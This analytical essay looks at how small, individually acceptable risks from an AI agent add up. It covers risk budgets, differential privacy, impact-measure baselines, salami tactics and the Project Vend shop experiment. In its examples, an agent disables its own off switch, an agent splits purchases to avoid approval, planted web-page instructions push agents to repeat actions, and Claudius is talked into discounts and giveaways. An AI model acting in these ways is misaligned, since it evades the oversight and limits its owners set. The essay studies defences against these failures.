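Smith proposes judging whether a risk is negligible by how abnormal the outcome would be instead of how probable it is. An outcome is abnormal if it would call for special explanation. When a sober driver in a working car has a fatal accident on a short trip, we expect to learn that the brakes failed or somebody ran into the road. Drawing a poisoned pill from a pile that contains some needs no such explanation, whichever poisoned pill it is. On this view, you may ignore the risk of the accident but not the risk of the pill, even if only one pill in a billion is poisoned.

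In another of Smith's examples, which is closer to a long agent run, a visitor who spends an hour unprotected in a quarantine building has an 80% chance of catching the disease. The chance of catching it in any given second is only about 1 in 4,500, so anyone who ignores risks of that size could ignore the risk in each second and walk in. But catching it in the first second would be no more surprising than catching it at all. Infection would not be abnormal in any particular second, so the visitor must not ignore the risk in any of them.

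When risk is measured by abnormality, an unacceptable risk can't be divided into acceptable ones, because "X or Y" is only as abnormal as the less abnormal of the two. If a leak somewhere in the run is too normal to ignore, then a leak at some particular step must be too normal to ignore as well.

Suppose each of the shop's emails has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking, but only through some bizarre accident that would need a lot of explaining. The same rule lets the agent ignore the risk from each email, and also the risk of a leak at some point in the year, although that probability is 45%. Smith admits that very probable outcomes can count as negligible on this account, and finds this troubling. Smith suggests a stricter standard when the stakes are high, and adds that the theory permits an agent to ignore such risks but never requires it to. That is not enough for an owner worried about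 accumulated risk. Abnormality gives her a useful reason not to dismiss small risks, but it should not replace adding them up.

### Harm already done and risks already taken

If a leak does happen in June, should it affect whether the agent sends the next email? Lazar (2016) asks a similar question in *Anton's Game*, where a killer will murder his victim unless you flip a coin. If it lands tails, somebody else dies and you face the same choice again. Flipping until the coin lands heads leads to one death on average (½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on), but there is no limit to how many people could die first.

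Lazar's *Ethics and Expectations* gives a version with a runaway trolley, which his *Moral Sunk Costs* (2018) develops. The trolley is heading for five people. Pulling a lever either stops it harmlessly or sends it round a loop, where it kills one person and comes back towards the five. Suppose saving five lives justifies at most one expected death, and you have already pulled the lever once and killed somebody.

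On the Quota View, you must stop because you have already caused all the harm permitted. This is hard to accept if the next pull has a 99.9% chance of saving all five, or if the person now on the loop would lose only a finger. On the Prospective View, past deaths do not matter in themselves, so if the first pull was justified, the hundredth is too. But a hundred people might then die to save five, which is also hard to accept.

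Lazar proposes a middle position, the Discount View, on which your reasons to save the five weaken with each failed attempt but never fall below a certain level. Part of your reason is the value of their lives, which does not change. Another part is what you owe them out of respect, and after several attempts they have had a fair chance. Lazar supports this by imagining two such tracks, one on which three people have already died in failed attempts and one that has just started. If you can pull only one lever, it seems you should choose the new track.

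Jeff McMahan, who defends the Prospective View, thinks we want to stop after repeated failures because they suggest we misjudged the odds. Lazar answers that the example stipulates known odds. In a real shop the owner doesn't know the odds, so McMahan's point matters there. The owner in the earlier example thought the emails were equally likely to be perfectly safe or to leak at a rate of 1 in 5,000. One leak would prove that they are not perfectly safe and double her estimate of the risk. A year without leaks would cut her original estimate by more than half.

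The Discount View helps her less. Lazar does not say how fast the reasons weaken, so an agent cannot use the view to decide when to stop. The view also concerns what you owe to the people you are trying to save, whereas the emails only save staff time. Lazar says we should lean towards disregarding past costs when the aim is simply to make people better off.

A limit on total risk works only if the owner keeps counting past risks that caused no harm. After 3,000 emails without a leak, no customer has suffered, and if the owner is sure of the odds, the next email is as risky as the first. The chance of a leak in the remaining 3,000 is 26%. To keep the yearly risk below 1%, she should have stopped the agent after 100 emails, but at that point she could reason that those risks were behind her and start counting again. If she did this after every hundred, the agent would send all 6,000 emails,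 and the chance of a leak, calculated on 1 January, would have been 45%.

With the shared log, she has a simpler reason to count them. A thief can still steal in December what the agent copied in March, so the earlier copies are still a risk.

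## Limits on the whole run: budgets and starting points

An owner who wants earlier copies to keep counting can set one limit for the whole year instead of testing each step. Reinforcement learning researchers express this as a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process is a model of step-by-step choice. It lists the possible states, the actions available in each, the chance that an action leads to each next state, and the reward for taking it. The constrained version adds a cost for each step and a limit, d, on the total. The agent should

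maximise the expected value of r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

while keeping the expected value of c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T at or below d

where r is a step's reward, c is its cost and T is the number of steps.

In the shop, the reward is the minutes saved, the cost is the number of records copied, and the limit d could be 2,500. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes this constrained objective as one of the most popular ways to set up a safe learning problem. Under it, the agent can make 2,500 copies and then no more, as it could when slack was granted once for the whole year, whereas a strict ranking with privacy first would forbid every copy.

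### A price for each record

Many algorithms handle the limit by turning it into a price, λ, which mathematicians call a Lagrange multiplier. The agent then maximises

total reward − λ × (total cost − d)

If λ never changes, λ × d is a constant and cannot affect any decision. The agent then maximises the minutes saved minus λ minutes for each record, which is an ordinary weighted sum with no limit in it.

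No fixed penalty per copy makes the shop's agent stop at 2,500 copies. Every copy saves ten minutes, so the agent copies every record if the penalty is below ten minutes and none if it is above ten. At exactly ten, it has no reason to prefer one number of copies to another. A fixed penalty works better when the savings vary. If the savings from the 6,000 copies were spread evenly between 0 and 20 minutes, the agent would make only the 2,500 most useful copies at a penalty of 11 minutes 40 seconds. But if 9,000 customers needed help that year, it would make 3,750 copies at the same penalty.

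*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same problem in a patrol task. An agent moving between a base and two sites must spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Suppose each step at the base earns 1 point and the designer chooses a bonus for each site. If both bonuses are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little for the sites. If one site's bonus is above 1 and higher than the other's, the agent stays at that site forever. If both are exactly 1, every plan earns the same, so the agent has no reason to prefer one that meets the time requirements.

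To fix this, they keep adjusting the bonuses while the agent works. A site's bonus rises when the agent has spent too little time there and falls when it has spent enough, so the bonus tracks the shortfall. They prove that the agent then meets its requirements in the long run with probability one.

In the shop, the penalty for each copy would rise whenever the agent got ahead of the pace for 2,500 a year. The agent might copy everyone for two weeks and then nobody for three. A long-run average suits patrols, because extra time at a neglected site makes up for an earlier absence. It suits privacy less well, because making fewer copies later does not recover records that a thief has already taken from the log.

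### Averages and discounting

A limit on the expected total restricts the average across possible runs, so a single run can far exceed the limit. If 99 runs in 100 expose no customer records and the other exposes all 10,000, the average is 100 records per run, and the agent satisfies a limit of 100.

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result in a simulation where an agent balances a double pendulum, designed so that staying safe makes the task harder. Agents trained by two standard methods prioritized the task from some starting positions and safety from others. They met the safety limit on average, but in some runs they behaved much like an agent with no safety training.

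Averages still catch the kind of drift that happens in every run. An agent that copies 6,000 records every year has an average of 6,000. Discounting, which gives later costs less weight, can hide even that. With the discount factor γ at 0.99, a cost of 1 at every step adds up to

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100

however long the run lasts. An agent with a discounted limit of 100 could copy a record at every step for ever. If it exposed all 10,000 customers at step 1,000, that would count as less than half a record.

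Discounting amounts to assuming a length for the agent's run. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) relates discounted limits to limits on runs of random length that have the same chance of ending at every step. With γ at 0.99, that chance is 1% and the run lasts about 100 steps on average, far fewer than the 6,000 the shop's agent takes.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on walking and flying robots, shows how the error grows. Its method limits total cost so that a robot stays safe throughout a run with a chosen probability. This guarantee is exact without discounting, but with discounting it can fall short by an amount that grows in proportion to T(1 − γ) when γ is close to 1. For T = 6,000 steps, T(1 − γ) is 60 if γ is 0.99 and 0.06 if γ is 0.99999. Because the shop's year has an end, the owner can avoid the problem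 by not discounting the cost.

Wachi and colleagues compare seven kinds of limit. Four of them, without discounting, would work like this in the shop:

| What the limit applies to | What the owner would ask for | Would it prevent 6,000 copies a year? |
|---|---|---|
| The average total | An average of at most 2,500 copies a year | Not reliably: it could still happen in five years out of twelve |
| The total in every run | Never more than 2,500 copies in a year | Yes |
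| The chance of ever reaching an unsafe state | At most a 1% chance that the log ever exceeds 2,500 records | Yes, in at least 99 years out of 100 |
| The cost of each step | At most one copy per step | No |

The third kind best fits the risky emails discussed earlier, but Wachi and colleagues note that it is hard to solve directly. Researchers often limit the expected number of failures instead, because the chance of at least one failure can never be higher than that number. For example, the shop's 6,000 emails would cause 0.6 leaks on average, while the chance of at least one leak is 45%. The substitute is therefore cautious, and it also lets the agent simply add up the risks as it goes.

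### Telling the agent how much is left

An agent can stay within a total limit only if it knows how much it has already used. A threshold on future losses failed in the shop because it didn't count the copies already made.

Sootla and colleagues add the remaining budget to the state. The budget starts at d and falls by the cost of each step. During training, the agent receives a penalty at every step after the budget has gone below zero. They prove that with an infinite penalty, the best policy stays within budget with probability one, provided that this is possible at all. In practice they use a large finite penalty, so the guarantee is only approximate.

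In their pendulum tests, agents trained by the standard methods sometimes exceeded the limit, and the budget-aware agents did not. In a more complicated simulation, the budget-aware agents exceeded it in a few runs. The researchers tested each of five trained versions on 100 runs, too few to rule out a failure rate of one in a thousand.

They also tried hiding the remaining budget from the double-pendulum agent while keeping the penalty. The agent became overcautious, leaving much of the budget unused and doing worse at the task. So an owner who worries that a budget will make her agent less useful has a reason to show it how much of the budget is left.

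A visible balance also helps the agent use the budget well. Suppose again that some copies save 20 minutes and others almost nothing. If the agent has 100 copies left in June, it should keep them for the customers whose cases are hardest to look up, but if it has 2,000 left in mid-December, it can copy nearly anyone's record. In effect, the agent sets a minimum time saving that justifies a copy, as before, but recalculates it from the balance and the time remaining.

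The developer of an LLM agent can write the remaining budget into the prompt, but this is unreliable on its own. In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) cite earlier research in which models often exceeded tight limits on how much text they could produce. They recommend a separate program that counts what the agent uses and stops it at the limit, whether or not the agent cooperates.

### When the budget runs out

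The owner also has to decide what happens at copy 2,501. The agent could stop, ask her or start a new budget.

Stopping does little harm in the shop, since staff can look customers up themselves, but it can be harmful elsewhere. An agent that stops halfway through moving customer records to a new database leaves two databases to guard instead of one. Such an agent needs to keep part of its budget for finishing safely. When several agents share a budget, Ye and Tan suggest reserving 10% to 15% of it for coordination and unexpected use.

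If the agent asks the owner for permission, it needs to tell her that the log holds 2,500 records and, at the current rate, will hold 6,000 by the end of December. The question "May I copy one more record to save ten minutes?" leaves out these totals, and she would have said yes to it all year.

Renewing the budget makes sense when the harm fades or new income can cover it, as with a monthly spending cap. The harm from the log does not fade, and new income cannot cover it. With a fresh budget of 2,500 every January, the agent could copy all 10,000 customers' records in four years. The more often the budget renews, the closer it comes to allowing slack at every step. If the owner wants to renew it, she should first have the agent delete the old entries, though that will not help customers whose records have already been stolen.

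### Adding up small privacy losses

The agent can add up the loss from whole records by counting them, but the loss from statistics is harder to measure. Suppose the agent publishes figures such as the number of customers in each district who complained about a kettle. One figure reveals very little about any customer, but thousands together may reveal a great deal.

Differential privacy has exact rules for this. A program adds random noise to each answer, and a number ε (epsilon) limits how much the answer can reveal about one person. If the answer is ε-differentially private, including or removing any one person's data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 1.01 when ε = 0.01.

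*Composition Basics* explains that the guarantee for a whole series of analyses depends on the number of analyses and the ε of each. The simplest rule is to add the ε values. For 6,000 queries at ε = 0.01, the total is 60, which guarantees practically nothing because e^60 is about 10²⁶.

A better rule, the advanced composition theorem, allows a small probability δ that, roughly speaking, the guarantee fails. *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2018) credits it to Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan. For k queries, the total becomes

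ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

With k = 6,000, ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the first part is about 4.07 and the second about 0.60, so the total is roughly 4.7 instead of 60.

The main term grows with the square root of the number of queries, as the computer scientist Adam Smith (2025) explains in *Lecture 10*. Because of the noise, some answers are evidence that a person is in the data and others are evidence against it, so much of the evidence cancels out. The second term does not cancel, so it grows in proportion to the number of queries and overtakes the first after about 274,000 queries.

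A total of 4.7 still allows the probabilities to differ by a factor of about 107. Someone who initially saw a 1% chance that a certain customer was in the data could end up about 52% sure. An owner who wanted to keep the total at 1 would have to stop after 100 queries under the simple rule and about 337 under the better one. Each of the 6,000 queries looks harmless, but under either rule the owner has a definite point at which to refuse the next one.

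These rules hold even if the agent chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers, as agents usually do. They do not apply to the shop's log, because copying a record adds no noise, so no finite ε describes the loss. Trust and honesty have no agreed unit like ε. Someone who wants a budget for them has to count something cruder, such as the number of emails that push customers to buy.

### Where to measure the loss from

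Even a small limit gives little protection if the starting point resets at each review. Suppose a firm measures how far customers trust its emails and lets its agent lower the score by up to 1% between reviews, measured from the score at the last review. If the agent uses the full 1% each time, the score halves after 69 reviews, because 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5. With weekly reviews that takes about sixteen months, even though every reviewer applies the rule correctly. If the reviewers measured from the original score instead, the rule would allow a total fall of only 1%.

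The state against which someone measures a loss is called the baseline. Researchers have studied the choice closely in work on impact measures, which penalise an agent for changing things that its task did not require it to change. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare three baselines:

| Baseline | What the designer compares the present with | A problem it can cause |
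|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | The agent prevents changes that other people want |
| Inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes its own good work |
| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Earlier losses become part of the baseline |

Their example for the starting state is a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so an agent that has nothing to do with the meal may take the sushi off the belt to avoid a penalty.

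In the example for the inaction baseline, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. If the agent had never acted, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. The agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to remove the deviation.

The stepwise baseline avoids both problems. The customer would have eaten the sushi whether or not the agent took its latest step, and the agent is penalized only once for moving the vase. In simulations on small grids, agents that used this baseline with either of two suitable measures of change behaved well in all three main tests. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli also favour it in *Conservative Agency* (2019). Their measure of side effects, like Nayebi's, is based on how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue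 other goals. They compare the action with doing nothing.

The stepwise baseline, however, is weak against cumulative drift because it captures only the latest change. When the shop's agent considers its 6,000th copy, the stepwise baseline shows a difference of one record, while the other two show a difference of 6,000 because they start from an empty log.

Whether this does damage depends on how the designer calculates the penalty. If she calculates the total harm from each log and subtracts one from the other, she correctly gets 24 minutes. If she instead calculates the harm only from the size of the gap between the logs, which is one record, she gets 0.002 minutes. This is the same outdated figure from January, and the agent will keep copying.

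Delayed harm causes a further problem. If the agent puts a vase on the belt and it breaks two steps later, the baseline already includes the broken vase by then. Krakovna and colleagues solve this by comparing projected futures with and without the agent's latest action. In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent disables its own off switch shortly before it would have shut down. Comparing only one step ahead gives a penalty of 1, whereas comparing the agent's future with being shut down gives 1/(1 − γ), or 250 with the discount factor they used. In the shop, a copy made in March may not cause harm until December, so the designer has to project far ahead.

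Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline for judging an agent's actions. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent does nothing, the car crashes, so the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee over the seats. Similarly, an agent that has left a customer database open to the public could make careless changes and still do better than if it had done nothing.

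None of these tests shows how the baselines perform over a long run. Turner and colleagues' runs last at most 20 steps, and each test has one main thing for the agent to damage. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the approach by adjusting the penalty's weight as the agent works, which gives a guarantee about the long-run rate of bad outcomes. But even a low rate adds up to many bad outcomes if the agent works for long enough.

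The shop owner can avoid most of these difficulties because she knows which harm worries her. She can count the copies her agent has made since the log was empty. A customer who publishes her own address doesn't affect the count, so the agent has no reason to interfere. The agent also loses nothing by closing a leak that someone else caused, so it has no reason to reopen it.

### Normalisation of deviance

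People in organisations move their baselines too. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of the "normalisation of deviance" from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) recounts that engineers had for years recorded damage to the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Each time a shuttle returned safely, the damage seemed more acceptable and the next launch was easier to approve. The night before the disaster, engineers argued for a delay because of the cold. By then they had to prove the launch was unsafe, whereas earlier someone would have had to show it was safe.

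The people who approved the launch were competent and believed it was safe, but the record of safe flights was weaker evidence than it seemed. This was the shuttle programme's 25th mission, and even if every launch had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, there would have been a 38% chance that the first 24 were all safe.

Barkett and colleagues also discuss the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, after faulty sensor data led their software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had designed the software as a minor system for rare situations. During development, Boeing gave it more authority and made it depend on a single sensor, and an assessment found each change acceptable.

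They argue that AI companies are repeating the pattern. When a model passes its tests and its release causes no catastrophe, the company treats this as evidence that both the model and the tests are sound, and the next, more capable model starts from a looser standard. They recommend requiring separate safety evidence for each new generation and treating earlier releases as "precedent rather than proof".

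Barkett and colleagues chose disasters that investigators had documented thoroughly, and acknowledge that such cases show how the process works but not how often it ends in failure. Their case about AI rests largely on the analogy with these disasters. A good record still has some value. In the email example, a year without leaks gave the owner good reason to lower her estimate of the risk, but not to let the agent start emailing records to outside contractors, because the year's emails had all gone to staff.

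### Running totals in current agent tools

Some developers now give agents budgets like those described above, mostly to limit computing costs. Ye and Tan begin with a team whose two agents asked each other for clarification for eleven days, at a cost of $47,000. Their system limits how much text an agent processes, how many calls it makes to other software, how long it runs and how much it spends. A separate program checks the totals after each action and halts the agent when it reaches a limit.

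In a test on 70 programming problems, agents with budgets used 90% fewer tokens on average than agents without budgets. They solved 52.9% of the problems, compared with 60% for agents without budgets. The difference in solve rate was not statistically significant, but a test with only 70 problems could easily have missed a real drop.

When one agent delegates work to others, their combined budgets must not exceed its own. An agent with a budget of 2,500 records could give five helpers 500 each. Without this rule, each helper might get a fresh limit of 2,500, and together they could copy the whole customer list.

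The program gets a call's token count only when the call is over. In one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the program halted it. Such an overrun wastes money, but with customer data a single call could expose every customer's records. A privacy budget should therefore count the records in a message before the agent sends it.

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) applies running totals to security. It focuses mainly on attackers who hide instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page. In one example, an agent has permission to restart a service. Each restart is allowed, but planted text could lead the agent to restart the service so often that nobody can use it.

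The RATION system has hard limits and softer thresholds. The hard limits come from the user's request, for example "at most three emails", and a monitoring program blocks any action that would break them. The thresholds apply to the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change data or contact outsiders, and the amount of text processed. Each threshold starts at the 95th percentile of past runs on similar tasks.

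When the agent is about to cross a threshold, the program holds the action and prompts the agent to reread the request and consider whether the action is necessary. If the agent still judges it necessary, it can propose the action again. The threshold then rises by half. After ten interventions, it is about 58 times its original level (1.5¹⁰), so a threshold that began at 20 calls would be 1,153.

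This keeps the system usable. If the program blocked everything above the 95th percentile, it would stop about one legitimate run in twenty. With rising thresholds, an agent that needs 6,000 calls and starts with a threshold of 20 faces only 15 interventions.

On the AgentDyn tests, attacks succeeded 53.7% of the time without any defence and 1.4% with the full system. Adding limits on totals from the user's request cut the rate from 22.4% to 9.1%, and adding the soft thresholds at the end cut it from 5.9% to 1.4%. The thresholds also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack, from 63.6% to 57.3%. On a telecoms test, they did not change the attack success rate.

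RATION also helped when there was no attacker. In one test, a web page the user had asked for was missing. Agents with no defence then did something unsafe in 83.3% of runs, such as probing addresses nobody had asked them to visit, while agents with RATION never did.

Cumulative drift is harder for such a system to stop than planted instructions, because the soft check relies on the agent to judge whether its action serves the request. An agent that has followed planted instructions may notice that its action doesn't. The shop's agent would answer, correctly, that the copy saves ten minutes, so it could pass all 15 checks. The checks would also become rarer as the log became more dangerous, with the last two at about 3,900 and 5,800 copies.

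Even the first check would never happen in the shop, because RATION keeps separate totals for each task and the 6,000 copies belong to 6,000 separate customer requests. The owner would need a total that carries over across requests. She should also be careful about updating the thresholds from recent runs. If the agent copies slightly more each month, the 95th percentile rises too, just as damaged seals came to look normal at NASA. A statistical alarm that is recalibrated on recent activity has the same weakness.

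Du and colleagues suggest that the program could refer a violation to a person, if one is available, along with the rule and the measured quantity. That would suit the shop, where the owner could set a first check at 1,000 records that goes to her rather than the agent, and a hard limit of 2,500 that no number of approvals can raise.

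## Salami tactics: when a decision is split into pieces too small to refuse

A limit that no number of approvals can raise protects the owner from salami tactics, which means obtaining in small pieces what the other side would refuse if asked for all of it at once. *Salami Tactics* (2021), a study of how states expand without provoking a major war, adds that each piece is usually a fait accompli. The other side does not consent beforehand, and must then either accept the change or bear the burden of reversing it.

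The term goes back to Hungary in the late 1940s. In the elections of November 1945, the Smallholders' Party won 56% of the vote and the Communists 17%. In *How we took over Hungary* (1952), a speech to party members, the Communist leader Matyas Rakosi explained how his party took power. The Communists kept demanding that the Smallholders expel their most "reactionary" members. In March 1946, after a demonstration by more than 40,000 workers, the Smallholders expelled 21 deputies, and more expulsions followed until their party began to fall apart. Rakosi called this "Salami Tactics".

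The Communists made their economic demands in the same way. They first asked for government control of the banks, and only later for nationalisation of the largest ones. They nationalised industry in four or five phases over several years. Rakosi says they started with modest claims so that their opponents would not join forces. The Communists also had the help of the occupying Soviet army, as Time magazine noted when it reported his account, so the slicing does not fully explain their success.

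### Why the defender gives way

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling jokes that a child must have invented salami tactics. A child told to stay out of the water sits on the bank with his feet in it. Then he stands up, wades, and wades a little deeper, and before long his parents are shouting at him not to swim out of sight. At each stage he can argue that hardly anything has changed.

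Suppose the parents had said that everyone would go home if he went in. Going home would spoil their afternoon too, so they have little reason to do it over wet feet. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* analyses threats like this, which would hurt both sides if carried out. Once the other side has acted, the person who made the threat has no reason to carry it out, because it was only meant to prevent the act. The other side can work this out in advance, so it does not believe a threat of massive retaliation against a small encroachment, which is one of Schelling's examples. In practice, Schelling writes, there is "some threshold below which the commitment is just not operative", and usually nobody knows exactly where it is.

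In *Salami Tactics*, the defender accepts a slice if it would lose more by retaliating than the present and future influence it expects to save. If retaliating means losing 100 and each slice is worth 5, the defender should retaliate only if it expects to save more than 20 slices, counting the one just taken. A defender who expects 30 slices and is sure that retaliation would save them all should therefore retaliate at the first. Slicing works on a rational defender who expects few further slices or doubts that retaliation would succeed, so the other side has a strong incentive to present its ambitions as limited.

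The shop's owner faces a similar trade-off, even though her agent is not trying to exploit her. If her only sanction is to switch the agent off, she would lose everything it does for her, and she will not do that over one copied record.

Schelling's best-known remedy is a clear line that everyone already recognises. In a later chapter of the book, excerpted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), he compares a wartime rule of "no gas" with a rule of "some gas". The second raises questions about how much, where and against whom, and two enemies who can barely communicate will not settle them. Similarly, if one side uses a nuclear weapon on a uniquely important bridge, it will soon find a second target almost as compelling. A recognised line makes even a small first violation worth reacting to. One shell of gas does little damage, but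 both sides know that it ends the convention.

By this standard, 2,500 records is a poor limit because record 2,501 is no different from record 2,500. Schelling makes the same point about wages, where it is hard to commit firmly to $2.07½ an hour when someone can always ask why not $2.02¼. A rule of "no customer records in the shared log" would be much easier to defend, but the owner would lose the net 12,500 minutes a year that she gains from the first 2,500 copies. She can keep the 2,500 limit if a program enforces it, since the program blocks the next copy whether or not blocking it seems worthwhile that day.

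The other remedy is to divide the threat into small steps as well. Schelling suggests that a man who wants to kick a dog should face a modest punishment for each step he takes towards it. A donor country that would never cut off all its aid can make a small cut for each small misuse of funds. Schelling advises against defining the offence by some critical amount when the cumulative effect is what matters. For the shop, that would mean setting a penalty for each copy based on the harm it adds. This would preserve the useful copies, but somebody would have to notice every copy and work out its penalty.

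### Splitting by an opponent or by an incentive

Rakosi used salami tactics deliberately, and people sometimes do the same to AI systems by dividing a harmful request into parts that each look innocent. But a decision can also be split up when nobody is trying to defeat an opponent.

An incentive can lead an agent to split a decision into small pieces. Suppose an office agent needs approval for any purchase over $100, approval takes two days, and the agent's score depends on how quickly supplies arrive. Three orders of $90 arrive sooner than one order of $270. An agent trained on that score will tend to place small orders, even if it never considers why large ones are slow. The company has no opponent to deter, and a threat would not address the cause, which is the incentive. The company could approve large orders faster, which takes up managers' time, or exclude the approval delay from the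 score, which removes a reason for the agent to plan ahead.

Dividing work among several agents or programs can also split a decision. In *Compositional Policy Violations*, Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase for cases where every step satisfies its own rule but the full sequence breaks the rule for the whole. They propose a monitoring system as the answer, and three of the four authors list addresses at RunCtrl, a company in this business. The authors constructed their cases as illustrations and ran no experiment, so the cases show how such violations could happen but not how often they do.

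### Three purchases and four exceptions

In the simplest case of salami tactics, an agent buys office supplies under two rules. It may not spend more than $100 on one purchase without approval, or more than $250 in a day. It makes three $90 purchases that day, each within the first rule, and spends $270 in total, which is over the daily limit.

Kurady and colleagues argue that step-level checks cannot catch such a violation, however accurate they are. This is true only if the checks don't take the running total into account. A check that includes the $180 already spent will block the third purchase. This case is also easier than the shop's log because somebody had already set a $250 limit.

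A commercial insurer requires its staff to escalate any application with three or more material exceptions, meaning significant departures from its guidelines. A program reads an application and flags four: an expired certificate, one property that seems to have two addresses, a past loss that nobody has classified, and a discrepancy in the floor area. A second program decides that the two addresses are the same place, leaving three exceptions. A third decides that the past loss duplicates a claim already on file, leaving two. A fourth decides that the floor area is within the permitted 5% tolerance, leaving one. The program that handles escalation finds one exception, fewer than the three required for escalation, and lets the application through.

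Each component had authority to make its decision, and none had authority to decide who reviews the application. Together they did decide it.

Kurady and colleagues require that no single component be responsible. Any one of the three decisions, applied alone to the original four exceptions, would leave three, and the insurer would still escalate. Two decisions bring the count below the threshold, so whichever component runs second is responsible for crossing it. If the insurer runs a different component second, that component becomes responsible, even though its own behavior hasn't changed.

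The same is true of copy 2,501 in the shop, because which customer's record it is depends only on when customers happened to write in. But in any actual order, one step crosses the line, so these cases do not prove that a series can go wrong without any wrong step.

Whether the three decisions broke the insurer's rule depends on what kind of decisions they were. Kurady and colleagues distinguish correcting an error, which has one right answer, from making a judgement call, where reasonable people could differ. If the two addresses are one property and the loss is a duplicate, there were never more than two exceptions, and letting the application through was correct. The insurer has a problem only if at least two of the three decisions could reasonably have gone the other way.

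Suppose each of the three decisions about an application has a 20% chance of being wrong, and the application should go to a senior underwriter if at least two are wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance of that is about 10%. If one language model makes all three decisions and tends to get them wrong together, the chance could be as high as 20%. Splitting the work among components therefore gives less protection than it seems to when the same model runs them all.

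### Repairs and their costs

The right fix depends on where the quantity changes. Kurady and colleagues describe two further cases. In one, an insurer must refer any account with more than $250,000 of recent losses to a manager. The program checks the account when it shows $210,000, but nothing rechecks it after a later document adds $75,000. In the other, a file goes through a series of summaries. Each is faithful to the previous one, but only one of five important facts remains when an underwriter reads the file and approves it.

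| Case | Where the quantity changes | Repair | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three $90 purchases | Across separate actions, with nobody keeping a total | Add a check on the total | Someone must work out which actions belong together |
| $75,000 added late | After the check | Check the final figure before committing | Decisions wait until all the documents are in |
| Four exceptions cut to one | Before the check, in the steps that prepare the count | Recount from the original evidence | The insurer must keep that evidence and find an independent judge |
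| Facts lost in summaries | In the file the reviewer reads | Decide again from the original application | Almost as much work as not automating |

Moving a check to the end fixes the problem of the late document but not the four exceptions, because the program that handles escalation already runs last. Longer summaries wouldn't necessarily help the underwriter either. Kurady and colleagues cite research on financial summaries in which a higher word limit barely reduced the number of changed decisions.

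The recount can miss errors because the monitoring system must also judge whether each exception is material, which is a matter of interpretation. If it uses a language model with similar tendencies to the one it is checking, that model may make the same judgments and find nothing wrong. Kurady and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that no recount is possible once a component has deleted the exceptions it dismissed.

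Their system would record every prompt, file access and handoff, and discard nothing, which would create a privacy risk. For the shop's owner, the record would be another full copy of her customers' details, and she would have to guard it more carefully than she guards the shared log.

### Project Vend

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, put the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, where it gave away money a little at a time. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Under its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, it had to generate profits and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. The value at risk was therefore the shop's money, and the shop lost some of it.

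Customers talked Claudius into issuing numerous discount codes, and many others then used those discounts to bring down prices it had already quoted them. Claudius also gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube.

Some of these concessions were defensible when Claudius made them. One discount code costs little and may bring a customer back, so a reviewer who saw only the message offering it might well approve it. Lowering a quoted price because another customer paid less is harder to justify, since the main argument for it is the earlier concession. Schelling describes the same process in border incidents, where an intrusion that nobody challenges becomes a precedent for the next.

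Claudius also offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who, as one of them pointed out, made up 99% of its customers. Staff discounts are normal in a shop that mostly serves the public, but this one cut prices for nearly every customer. A reviewer who knew who the customers were should have refused it on the first day.

Other concessions were simply mistakes, such as giving away a tungsten cube, which a reviewer would be very unlikely to approve. Claudius also quoted prices for metal cubes without looking up what they cost, and the shop's value fell most sharply when it bought a large batch to sell at a loss. Much of the damage therefore did not come from cumulative drift.

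The discount codes are the best evidence for drift. After discussing the employee discount, Claudius announced a plan to eliminate the codes, but within days it was issuing them again. Like the owner with her log, it rejected the policy when asked about it as a whole but still agreed to customers' individual requests. Poor memory could produce the same behaviour, though, and Anthropic reports that memory was a substantial problem in this phase.

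Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools, in which Claudius always had access to what it had paid for its stock. Claudius also had a manager, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash. Under the manager's rules, all financial decisions needed the manager's approval, and no price could leave a margin below 50%.

After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up all the revenue, whereas a discount usually gives up only part. Cash refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many.

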